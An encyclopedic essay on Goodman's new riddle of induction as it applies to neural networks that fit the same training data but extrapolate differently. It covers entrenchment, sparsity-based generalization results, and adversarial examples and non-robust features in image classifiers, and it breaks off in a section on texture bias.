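# Goodman's new riddle of induction and neural networks that agree on their training data

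## Goodman's riddle and what it asks of a trained network

The new riddle of induction is a problem about how to generalize from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman first published it in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He noticed that any set of observations fits many generalizations equally well, and that those generalizations disagree about cases nobody has observed yet. His example was the colour of emeralds.

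Neural networks raise the same problem. A neural network is a computer program containing many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune until the program gives the right answers on a set of examples. Two networks can agree on all those examples and still give different answers on the next input. Goodman thought that "entrenchment", roughly the record of a word's use in earlier predictions, favours one generalization over its rivals. A network that sorts photographs does not obviously have a vocabulary with a history of use, so it is an open question what, if anything, favours one generalization over another in its case.

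### Green and grue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the riddle with two examples. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper conducts, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is a third son. Both generalizations are formed from their evidence by the same grammatical step, so grammar cannot explain the difference. Philosophers call the copper generalization "lawlike", meaning that its instances confirm it and that it supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if this spoon had been copper, it would have conducted electricity, but a stranger would not have become a third son by walking into the room.

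It would be convenient if lawlike generalizations carried some visible mark. Goodman's example suggests that they don't. Choose a time t in the future and define two new colour words:

- A thing is *grue* if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if someone observes it before t and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is green.

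Suppose a gemologist working before t has a notebook recording many emeralds, all of them green. Each is also grue, because it is green and she observed it before t. She could replace every "green" in the notebook with "grue" without introducing an error, so her observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" as much as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses disagree about any emerald first examined after t, which would be green under the first description and blue under the second if "green" and "grue" respectively apply to all emeralds. The choice of blue is arbitrary, and the same observations also support hypotheses with any other colour in its place, or any other future date in place of t.

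On this definition no stone changes colour. The grue hypothesis implies that the emeralds still in the ground at t have been blue all along. Some writers prefer a version in which things do change colour. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), a paper on machine learning, defines grue as "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter". Both versions raise the riddle, but people may answer the second by saying that stones do not turn blue at midnight, which does not address Goodman's own version.

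The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that only "purely qualitative" predicates, whose definitions refer to no particular time or place, are fit for induction. This would rule out "grue", because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that whether a definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts with. To explain "green" to people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, one would have to say that a thing is green if someone observes it before t and it is grue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is bleen. This definition is correct, because the green things are exactly the grue ones among things observed before t and exactly the bleen ones among everything else. For these speakers, then, it is the definition of "green" that mentions a time. The definitions have the same form in both directions, so neither their grammar nor their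 logic singles out green.

Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, points to another of Goodman's replies. Goodman doubted that anyone could tell which predicates are qualitative except by asking which ones work well in inductions, but that is what needs explaining.

Even with this doubt set aside, the ban on times and places is both too strict and too lax, as Thorn and Schurz (2024) find in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*. It is too strict because many sound inductions mention places. For example, a pollster can estimate from a random sample how many members of a group are French by birth. It is too lax because one can build a grue-like predicate entirely out of qualitative parts. One can describe each object in the sample in so much detail that nothing outside the sample fits any of the descriptions, join the descriptions with "or", and add any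 property at all as a final alternative. Everything in the sample satisfies the resulting predicate, and projecting it leads to the conclusion that everything outside the sample has the added property. This construction closely resembles a network that has memorized its examples one by one and does something unrelated on all other inputs.

### Goodman's rules of projection

To find the difference, Goodman turned from the definitions of words to how people had used them. He called the step from observed to unobserved cases "projection", and a hypothesis "projectible" when its observed instances properly support it for unobserved cases. His theory sorts hypotheses in two stages.

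The first stage compares a hypothesis with the evidence. A hypothesis is *supported* if some observed cases fit it, *violated* if some observed case contradicts it, and *exhausted* if no unobserved cases remain. Before t, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" do equally well, because both have many supporting instances, no counterexamples, and unexamined emeralds left to cover. A green emerald first examined after t would violate the grue hypothesis, but the riddle concerns the time before that, when no observation distinguishes the two.

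The second stage compares the predicates' histories. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have actually projected it, meaning that they adopted hypotheses that used it while some of the cases were still unexamined. "Green" has been projected very often and "grue" almost never. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate is true of, so a predicate shares the past projections of every other predicate true of exactly the same things. A newly coined synonym for "green" is therefore already as entrenched as "green". "Grue" does not share that record, because it and "green" are true of different things among the stones nobody observes before t. Goodman also allowed a predicate to inherit entrenchment from one it derives from, so a new scientific term can have some entrenchment before anyone has projected it.

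When two hypotheses have equally good empirical records and conflict with each other, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides its rival. The verdicts then follow:

- A hypothesis is *projectible* if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and better entrenched hypotheses override everything that conflicts with it.
- It is *unprojectible* if it is unsupported, violated or exhausted, or if some other hypothesis overrides it.
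- It is *nonprojectible* if it and a conflicting hypothesis both pass the first stage and nothing overrides either of them.

"All emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue", so the grue hypothesis is unprojectible and the gemologist should expect green stones. The nonprojectible case is less familiar. Suppose every stone examined so far from a certain mine is green, every large stone examined so far anywhere is blue, and nobody has yet seen a large stone from that mine. The two generalizations make contradictory predictions about such a stone, and both use well-established words. Under Goodman's rules, neither overrides the other, so a careful gemologist would decline to predict the stone's colour.

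### The accident objection

Dorst reports that philosophers often find entrenchment, which depends on a word's history, too accidental to support an inductive logic, and that they complain of getting a description when they wanted a justification. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which discusses Goodman and deep learning, attributes to him the somewhat pessimistic conclusion that, for all anyone knows, the preference for "green" reflects "an arbitrary historical contingency". Green things may strike people as alike only because their ancestors found it useful to notice them. If those ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen, a gemologist who followed Goodman's rules would expect blue emeralds after t.

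Goodman accepted much of this, but he thought the objectors were demanding something nobody can have. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that no argument can show that induction will not mislead people. Goodman added that deduction is no better off. A deductive inference is valid because it follows the rules of logic, and the rules are right because they fit the inferences that people accept on reflection. When a rule and a judgement conflict, people amend one or the other until they agree, a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls later named "reflective equilibrium". Goodman did not mind that this is circular. He wrote of rules and inferences that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either", and he held that the same is true of induction.

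Three decades later, Goodman (1984) was blunter about the role of historical accident. He wrote that entrenchment results from "inertia modified by invention", and that why some categories rather than others became entrenched "does not matter here". On his view, a category is right because inductive practice has adopted it, so it is a mistake to say that practice adopted "green" because green was the right category all along.

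Whether this is an answer depends on what the riddle was asking for. Dorst separates two tasks: marking off the acceptable inductions from the unacceptable ones, and explaining why the acceptable ones deserve trust. Goodman cared about the marking off, and would have denied that any further explanation was to be had. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) presents him in much the same light, as someone who grants Hume's point about the future and asks only why people treat some equally supported statements as legitimate conjectures and others not. (Dorst thinks the theory fails even on these terms, because which predicates people projected in the past is itself open to grue-like doubt, a difficulty that belongs with puzzles about rule-following.)

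Entrenchment therefore escapes the accident objection when it is used to distinguish valid inductions from invalid ones. It is much less useful for judging whether the next prediction will be true, which is usually what someone with a predictive model wants to know.

One reason philosophers have offered for projecting "green" rather than "grue" is that "green" has a better record. Some predicates are built like "grue" but with a date already past, such as "green if observed before 1900, otherwise blue". Anyone who had projected those onto emeralds observed after the date would have been wrong, while people who projected "green" were right. This explains why nobody uses such predicates. But it counts against "grue" only if the failure of old grue-like predicates is evidence that new ones will fail too, and that inference is another induction.

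Thorn and Schurz instead ask under what conditions projecting grue would be unreliable. Suppose a box holds a hundred emeralds that are green whether or not anyone draws them out. Draw ten at random, and let "observed before t" mean "among the ten". All ten are both green and grue. Projecting green onto the other ninety gives the right answer and projecting grue gives the wrong one, whichever ten were drawn. This argument works given random sampling and what Thorn and Schurz call domain stability, which is roughly that objects keep their intrinsic properties whether or not they land in the sample. But using the argument requires already believing that emeralds keep their colour whether or not anyone draws them. And a gemologist working before t cannot sample randomly from all emeralds, because some will not be examined until after t. Engineers who train a network on last year's data likewise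 cannot sample the data it will receive later.

### What training fixes in a network

A network takes in a list of numbers and returns another. For a photograph, the input numbers are the brightness values of the pixels, and the output might be a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. The result goes to the next layer. Engineers choose the *architecture*, meaning how many units there are and how they connect, but they do not set the weights by hand.

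Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. When training stops, the weights no longer change, and the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

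Two networks f and g agree on the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ when f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) for every one of them. If some other input x* exists for which f(x*) and g(x*) differ, then f and g are rival projections of the same data. A very small case shows how easily this happens. Let the training inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 9, let the wanted output always equal the input, and consider two networks:

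f(x) = max(0, x)

g(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 10)

On every training input x − 10 is negative, so the extra unit in g contributes nothing and both networks return x. At x = 12, f returns 12 and g returns 12 − 2 · 2 = 8. Like "grue", g follows one pattern up to a boundary that no example has crossed and another beyond it. More training on the same ten examples would not, by itself, remove the extra unit. The unit outputs zero on all of them, and small changes to its weights leave that output at zero, so the training program calculates no change to those weights.

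However, engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which would gradually shrink the extra unit's weights towards zero, because shrinking them does not increase the error on the examples. The result would be close to f. This penalty is an *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit its data equally well. It favours f without carrying any information about the right answer at 12.

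Any network that generalizes must have some such bias. Well-known theorems show that networks can approximate practically any function, including the grue-like ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects the common view that these theorems explain why networks succeed, because histograms have the same ability and are not generally thought to predict new cases well.

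Classical learning theory does not solve the problem either. Its theorems from the 1980s concern new examples from the same source as the training examples. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* points out that they do not help with inputs from a different source, called *out of distribution* inputs, even where no one seriously expects a practical system to fail. The paper's example is a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture whose top-left pixel is yellow. If no training picture had a yellow pixel there, a function that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow fits the training set perfectly. The paper identifies this with Goodman's riddle and concludes that any explanation of success on such inputs must include some further principle. In *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction*, Lauc (2020) regards the "no-free-lunch" theorems as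 a formal version of the riddle. According to these theorems, no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all possible functions.

### Three questions about rival networks

People who worry about networks like f and g may have different questions in mind. Some want to know which function training will select. Others want to know which rule to attribute to a trained network, given its behaviour so far. Still others want to know which extrapolation is correct.

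Experiments can settle which rule training selects, at least for a given architecture and data set. Researchers can train many networks with different random seeds (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights) and check which rule each one learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes such a test on strings of brackets. The training examples fit two rules. One accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The test strings had equal counts but bad nesting, so the two rules gave different answers on all of them. Networks could settle on the counting rule, but they generally took longer to reach the nesting rule, and only three of the Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) followed it without exception. The networks that settled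 on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the kind of string they trained on. The rule a network ends up with can therefore depend on when training stops, even if its score on familiar strings stopped changing long before.

Attributing a rule to a finished network is a different business. A finished deterministic network already has an output for every input it accepts. The network g returns 8 for 12 whether or not anyone ever enters a 12. Nothing in g is still wavering between green and grue. The uncertainty belongs to the person who has watched g handle the numbers from 0 to 9 and concluded that it copies its input. Her conclusion is a hypothesis about the network, in the way that "all emeralds are green" is a hypothesis about emeralds, and Goodman's riddle bears on her reasoning. (Many language models choose their words partly at random. What is fixed in them is the probability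 of each output.)

She has some advantages over the gemologist. She doesn't have to wait for t, because she can enter a 12 or a false date now, and she can look at the weights. But she still can't check every input, since even a small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶.

Whether f or g is correct depends on something outside both the training examples and the network. If the task is to copy numbers, f is right about 12. If the numbers record units of fertilizer and the resulting yield, and yield falls once the dose passes ten units, g is right. In other tasks, the correct answer is the one the network's makers wanted, but they may not have worked out what they wanted for cases they never imagined.

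Only the questions about selection and correctness put the learner in the gemologist's position, where the rivals agree on all the evidence and diverge only beyond it. Even then, the gemologist can decline to predict when Goodman's rules favour neither side, whereas a network returns an output unless its designers gave it a way to abstain. Goodman could also use entrenchment to answer both questions, because he held that settled practice makes a category right. An engineer can't do the same, because a training procedure's preference for f doesn't determine what a field yields at twelve units of fertilizer.

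Several things might nonetheless play the role for a network that entrenchment played for Goodman. The learner's features, the properties of the input on which it can base its output, might serve as a basic vocabulary, perhaps one that matches natural kinds, the classes into which nature is supposedly divided. A preference for simple functions, meaning those with short descriptions in some stated language, might also play this role. The architecture and training procedure might together favour some functions over others, as the penalty on large weights favours f. Earlier learning might leave a record that influences later learning, since engineers commonly start with *pretraining* on a very large general body of data, then do *fine-tuning* on a smaller chosen set. Or the deciding factor might be the network's mechanism, the internal steps by which it turns an input into an output, which can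 differ between two networks that have so far given the same answers.

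## Green and grue emeralds as a two-feature learning problem

Goodman used entrenchment to favor green over grue. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Scott Aaronson, Lin Lin Lee and Jiawei Li rely on the learner's features instead. They assume that a learner receives the world already divided into features and should prefer rules that use few of them. They prove that such rules keep working when the data change, provided the change doesn't affect the relevant features.

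### The corner pixel and the emerald

Their opening example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which one corner pixel is always red. It then receives a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red corner pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The engineers want the network to output x. Another rule, x ⊕ y, gives the opposite answer whenever the corner is yellow. The symbol ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Because y is always 0 in training, the two rules agree on every training photograph. A network can also represent either rule about equally easily.

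Their model of the emerald puzzle has the same structure. The inputs are t, the time at which someone looks at a stone, and e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. With a capital T for the cut-off date, the two rules are:

green: f(t, e) = e

grue: f(t, e) = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise

Under the grue rule, sapphires switch too, from blue to green. If all the training examples come from before T, both rules fit them perfectly. Aaronson, Lee and Li prefer the green rule because it depends only on e, while the grue rule depends on both features.

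### Why the classical guarantee stops at the training distribution

The classical guarantee assumes that the training examples are independent random draws from some distribution D, and that the learner finds a rule that gets them all right. A rule that often errs on inputs from D is unlikely to get them all right. For example, a rule that errs on 5% of those inputs has only about a 1 in 28,500 chance (0.95²⁰⁰) of getting 200 random examples right.

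A learner with many rules to choose from might still pick a bad one that fits the examples by chance, so the theorem requires more examples for richer classes of rules. The measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some cut-off" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but cannot label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

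This argument eliminates a rule only if the rule makes errors on inputs from D. The rule x ⊕ y makes none, because D contains no yellow corners, so a million more photographs with red corners would not eliminate it. The argument fails to eliminate the grue rule for the same reason.

One repair is to require that anything fairly common in the test data was not too rare in the training data. Aaronson, Lee and Li prove a theorem of this kind, but it gives no guarantee when the test data contain inputs that never occurred in training, which is the case they care about. Older work on domain adaptation bounds the test error using a measure of how well the learner's rules can distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Changing a corner pixel can push that measure to its maximum, which makes the bound useless even though the change should be harmless.

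### Sparse rules

A rule is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n features. Let f be the true rule and h a rule the learner might pick, both k-sparse and both from some permitted class. The central theorem asks for this many training examples:

m ≥ C · (VCdim(Hₖ) + k log n) / ε · log(1/(δε))

- m is the number of training examples, and C is a fixed constant.
- Hₖ is the class of permitted rules on k features, and VCdim(Hₖ) is its VC dimension.
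- ε is the error rate the user will tolerate.
- δ is the tolerated probability of an unlucky training sample.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted k-sparse rule h that fits all m examples then agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of test inputs. This holds for any test distribution in which each combination of values of the features used by h or f is as frequent as in training. The other features can be distributed in any way.

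The proof relies on the fact that whether h and f agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same distribution in training and testing, h and f disagree equally often in both, so the classical guarantee that limits their disagreement in training also limits it in testing.

The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which k of the n features matter, and it is small. For rules that use ten features, it is about 66 with 700 features to search and about 138 with a million.

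A learner can fail on test data even if the distribution of the features used by the true rule stays the same. In the corner-pixel case, the true rule uses only x, and the mix of cats and dogs might not change. But a learner that used x ⊕ y would be wrong on every photograph with a yellow corner. The theorem covers that learner only for test photographs with red corners.

In the emerald example, k = 1 and rules may have a single cut-off. If emeralds and sapphires were found in mixed order, no cut-off date separates the green stones from the blue ones, so only a rule based on e fits. The theorem guarantees that this rule keeps working after T, as long as the proportion of emeralds among the stones stays the same.

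However, the theorem also assumes that f is 1-sparse, which here means that the true colours do not depend on the date. Setting k = 2 drops that assumption. Both rules then fit, and if the true rule does depend on t, training and testing have to match on t as well, which is impossible for dates after T. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on the truth being sparse in the given features, and anyone who doubts that emeralds will stay green can also doubt that premise.

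### Californian incomes and Texan incomes

Aaronson, Lee and Li illustrate the theorem with US census data from 2024. They trained a model to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, using records of 81,451 people in California and holding back a fifth to check the results. They then tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. The model was logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. It multiplies each column of data by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Only 287 of the 711 columns came from the features normally used for this task.

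A penalty on the size of the weights forced many of them to exactly zero. Varying the strength of the penalty produced models that used between 8 and about 702 columns. The accuracies below are averages over five random splits of the Californian data, with high and low earners weighted equally.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy, California (held back) | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
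| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Beyond about a hundred columns, adding more made almost no difference to performance in California but eventually lowered it by more than nine percentage points in Texas. At around the same size, the models began to use columns whose frequencies differ more between the two states. For example, place of birth is one of the features, and a column for people born in Texas would have very different frequencies in the two samples.

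The paper reports only an association between sparsity and accuracy. It compares the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns combinations of features, and the features that the true rule uses are unknown. The table gives another reason for caution, because more than half of the loss in Texas comes between 672 and 702 columns, where the models hardly differ in sparsity. Relaxing the penalty also lets the weights grow, so large weights on unstable columns may have reduced accuracy more than the number of columns did.

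Other evidence suggests that using fewer features is not an advantage in itself. For each of a series of prediction tasks, Nastl and Hardt (2024) selected the features that causally influence the outcome. Models that used all the available features were more accurate in every task than models that used only the causal ones, both on the original population and on new ones, and they lost no more accuracy on the new populations. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many non-causal features in those tasks were stable across populations, while several of the causal ones were not. Both findings are compatible with the theorem, which requires the features in use to stay stable, and a sparse rule has fewer features that could become unstable.

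### What networks do with an input that never varied

The theorem does not settle whether training finds the sparse rule. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on lists of +1s and −1s, and kept some combinations out of the training data. In this coding "exclusive or" becomes multiplication, so the two corner-pixel rules are x and x · y, with y = 1 throughout training.

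They found that Transformers tended towards the lowest-degree function that fitted the data, and so favoured single inputs over products of inputs. Random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, did the same. This tendency favours x over x · y whether or not x is correct. When the true rule was x₀ · x₁ and no training example had both inputs at −1, the networks learned something close to x₀ + x₁ − 1. This function is right on every training example, but gives −3 instead of 1 on the missing combination.

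Abbe and colleagues proved that, for some simple linear networks with small initial weights, the weights on an input that never varies in training end up with almost no influence. An input that is always 1 acts as a constant, and the network has other constants that can have the same effect. The constant in the last layer provides that effect early in training.

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) report in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that the preference for low-degree functions is less dependable when inputs can take more than two values. In one of their examples, the right answer was always 1 and the first input, x₁, was frozen at 1 during training. One random-features model converged to (2/5)x₁ + 3/5, which is correct throughout training but gives 1/5 when x₁ is −1. A Transformer ignored the frozen input in a similar task, but in another task it learned a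 function of degree four where a linear one would have fitted. For random-features models, Pushkin and colleagues restored the preference for low degree by encoding the inputs as evenly spaced points on a circle instead of as ordinary integers. The way inputs are encoded can therefore affect whether a network extrapolates in the simple way.

### Recoding the stones

Goodman's reply about speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" applies directly to the emerald model. Replace e with a new feature e′:

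e′ = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise

The old feature can be recovered from the new one in the same way:

e = e′ if t < T, and 1 − e′ otherwise

So the recoding loses no information. Substituting it into the two rules gives:

grue: f(t, e′) = e′

green: f(t, e′) = e′ if t < T, and 1 − e′ otherwise

With features t and e′, grue uses one feature and green uses two, so a learner that prefers sparse rules will predict blue emeralds after T. The theorem also holds for these features. If one assumes that the true rule is 1-sparse in t and e′, the theorem's guarantee applies to the grue rule.

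The matching condition may also fail to distinguish e from e′. If half the stones are emeralds both before and after T, then e and e′ each equal 1 for half the stones in both periods. If the proportions are unequal, at most one of the two features can keep the same distribution, but before T nobody has observed which one will.

Before T, e and e′ are equal for every stone. If an engineer trains one network on t and e and another on t and e′, with the same architecture, training procedure and random seed, both receive identical data and end up with identical weights. Suppose both networks have learned to output their second input. After T, the network that receives e predicts that new emeralds are green, while the one that receives e′ predicts that they are blue. The difference can't come from a bias in the architecture or training procedure, because the networks share both.

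Aaronson, Lee and Li acknowledge that in some ways of writing down the possible rules, x ⊕ y would be the natural one and x the complicated one. The same difficulty arises in the study of causes. *Green and grue causal variables* extends a 2007 result by Peter Spirtes, who showed that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. This suggests that no single set of causal variables is "correct".

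### Rules that depend on a few directions

Aaronson, Lee and Li remove part of this dependence on coding by generalizing sparse rules to *subspace juntas*, which are rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx). Here x is the list of n input numbers, and W is a table of weights with k rows, each of which produces one weighted sum of the inputs. The function g computes the output from those k sums alone. Each sum corresponds to a direction in the space of inputs, so the rule depends on k directions.

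Suppose we replace t and e with a = t + e and b = t − e. The green rule now depends on both features, because e = (a − b)/2, but it still depends on only one weighted sum of them. Any reversible linear change of coordinates changes the entries of W but not k. This matters for neural networks because their first layer typically mixes the inputs in this way.

The change from e to e′ isn't linear, because whether e flips depends on t, so counting directions does not undo it. Counting directions alone does not favour green even in the original coordinates, because the grue rule, like the green rule, can be written using one direction. If the days are numbered from 0 to 100, T is day 50, and s = t + 60e, then the grue rule is "green if 50 ≤ s < 110, otherwise blue". An emerald seen on day 20 has s = 80 and is green, and one seen on day 70 has s = 130 and is blue.

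The rules still differ in the function g. Green needs one cut-off, on e, while grue needs two, on s. The paper proposes building g from a limited number of polynomial cut-offs, because with no restriction on g the VC dimension is infinite and the paper's guarantee is meaningless. A learner allowed only one linear cut-off could not express grue if its inputs were t and e, but if they were t and e′ it could not express green, which becomes "green if 50 ≤ t + 60e′ < 110".

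### Sensors and channels

The remaining reply is that learners cannot choose their inputs so freely. Aaronson, Lee and Li start from the idea that experience always comes through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels. An instrument that measures how strongly a stone bends light can tell an emerald from a sapphire, so it supplies e. An engineer would have to add a clock and a switch to make it supply e′.

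Luigi Scorzato defends a fuller version in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. He argues that people can choose which words to treat as logically basic but have much less choice about what they can measure directly. His proposed test is that a direct measurement gives a value with a margin of error that has no gaps. A thermometer reading might be 20 ± 1 degrees, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

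Suppose a gemologist first sees a green emerald at almost exactly the cut-off time, and her clock could be wrong by a minute. In ordinary terms, her result is one small range of colours and one small range of times. In Goodman's vocabulary, it splits in two, because the stone is grue if she saw it just before the cut-off and bleen if she saw it just after. Because of this split, she has not measured grue directly by Scorzato's test.

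She could build a device that reports grue with a single wide margin, but it would be less accurate than her ordinary instruments. To match their accuracy, her theory would need another physical quantity, which would make it more complicated. Also, nobody can tell years later whether a green emerald in a drawer is grue or bleen unless someone recorded when it was first seen.

Scorzato does not think this test solves the riddle by itself, because a simple law followed by a long list of exceptions can pass it, so he combines it with a measure of how long a theory's assumptions are. The test alone still gives an asymmetry between e and e′ for anyone with ordinary instruments.

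The reply shares Goodman's premise that neither logic nor the data collected before T favours green, and it too explains the difference between green and grue by facts about the learner. It relies on different facts, though, since a new instrument can supply a usable feature on its first day, with no record of past projections. But the instrument's reliability raises the riddle again. Every test of the stone-sorting instrument took place before T, and an instrument that responded to e′ would have passed them all. Physicists know of no mechanism for such a switch, but their evidence also comes from before T. Scorzato accepts this limit. He treats the list of directly measurable quantities as one of a theory's assumptions and does not promise that the theory's predictions will come true.

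The reply is also weaker for cats than for emeralds. In the emerald model, the learner receives e as an input, whereas a camera image consists of thousands of brightness values. A rule for recognizing cats may use nearly all of them, so adding one more pixel in the corner hardly changes the number of inputs it uses. Sparsity can favour x over x ⊕ y only if the network has already computed a feature that represents "cat", and training determines what that feature is.

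## Image classifiers that rely on features people do not use

A network may identify cats by features that no person would recognize as catlike. Evidence for this comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, researchers added a faint pattern of pixel changes to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but the network labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

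Researchers at first blamed such errors on *overfitting*, meaning that the network had learned accidental patterns in its training pictures that do not recur in new ones. But in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner notes that an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others with different architectures and training sets, and even produces the same wrong label. Overfitting does not explain this, because accidental patterns in one training set should not affect networks trained on others.

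### A training set that looks mislabelled

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested the overfitting explanation. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked one of the ten classes at random, adjusted the pixels slightly until the network output that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that anyone would call a cat might now be labeled "ship". They then trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels.

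A person who tried to learn the ten classes from this training set would end up guessing, because what the pictures visibly show is unrelated to their labels, and would get about 10% right. The new network got about 63% right, compared with about 95% for a network trained on the original photographs.

In a stricter version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues relabeled every training image with the next class on the list, so cats were labeled "deer" and deer were labeled "dog". A network that learned from the animals people can see in the images would label ordinary cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The network they trained got about 44% of ordinary images right.

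The altered cats labelled "deer" had only the alteration in common with real deer. The first network's weights, learned from ordinary photographs, determined that alteration. So some pattern that people do not notice must occur in ordinary photographs of deer often enough to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature *non-robust*, because a tiny deliberate change to the image can reverse it. They also tried to remove these features from the training pictures. Networks trained on the modified pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that part of a normal network's accuracy comes from patterns people can't see.

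The online journal *Distill* published responses from several research groups. Buckner reports that even the initially sceptical groups replicated and largely extended the findings. Preetum Nakkiran's response limited the scope of those findings by showing that some adversarial examples come from defects in a single network. He constructed alterations that fooled one network but did not carry over to others, and a network trained on the altered pictures learned nothing useful about ordinary ones.

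In experiments by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, people looked at adversarial images, many of them apparent nonsense, and guessed which labels a computer would give them. They did better than chance on most of the images, so it is too strong to say that people can't see the patterns these classifiers use.

The hidden patterns led to thousands of correct labels on photographs outside the training set. That test could have counted against them, and the grue hypothesis has passed no such test before t. Entrenchment does not rule the patterns out, because it only settles conflicts between hypotheses, and a hypothesis about hidden patterns in unaltered photographs need not conflict with what people already believe deer look like.

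### Signal, noise and artefact

Buckner asks whether science should rely on features like these. Researchers had mostly debated whether the features were signal or noise, and he adds a third possibility, the *artefact*, a pattern that comes partly from the instrument or the method of processing. An artefact can still predict very well. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where a bright light was, although the flare was not in the scene. Buckner also gives the example of his migraine auras, jagged blind spots that spread across the field of vision. While he lived in Germany, he had them only when he cycled through a particular forest, probably because of the sunlight flickering between the trees. An aura reliably indicated that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

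Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature as an artefact just because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks drab to people, and a biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand a mating display. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise depend on patterns that are spread across the whole molecule and too complicated for people to grasp. Researchers who discarded those patterns could lose the best predictions available.

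He proposes three ways to separate artefacts from real patterns. The first is to study how artefacts arise. Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to an interaction between the data and the size of the steps in which the network built up an image, and could then reduce or remove them. Nobody has a comparable explanation for most non-robust features.

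He takes the next method, triangulation, from sociology. An investigator asks the same question using methods that differ as much as possible, and trusts an answer more if the methods agree. Non-robust features do well on this test when the methods are different architectures, since adversarial examples carry over between them, but worse when the training task changes. Ang Li and colleagues found in 2023 that these features were of little use to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of images. They concluded that the features are closer to shortcuts specific to one style of training. This is some evidence that the features are artefacts, though a real pattern could also be useful for one task and useless for another.

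The remaining method is intervention. Treating the migraine would have changed nothing in the forest, but if altering the pattern in a protein produced a different fold, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. The test is hard to apply to photographs of animals, because neither erasing the hidden deer pattern from a picture nor redrawing the deer's outline affects any deer. Intervening on the animal itself is not much better, since a cat remains a cat without its fur. So the test seems to count against the features people use as well as the ones they don't. Buckner allows that it may be too strict for some sciences, which could settle for patterns that stay reliable across many different situations.

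### Fur and outlines

By that weaker standard, we can compare networks with people using features that both can detect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) concerns convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, a common architecture for images. Earlier work had found that networks could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, using only patches too small to show an object's overall shape. In ordinary photographs, therefore, a rule based on either a cat's fur or its outline would predict the label well.

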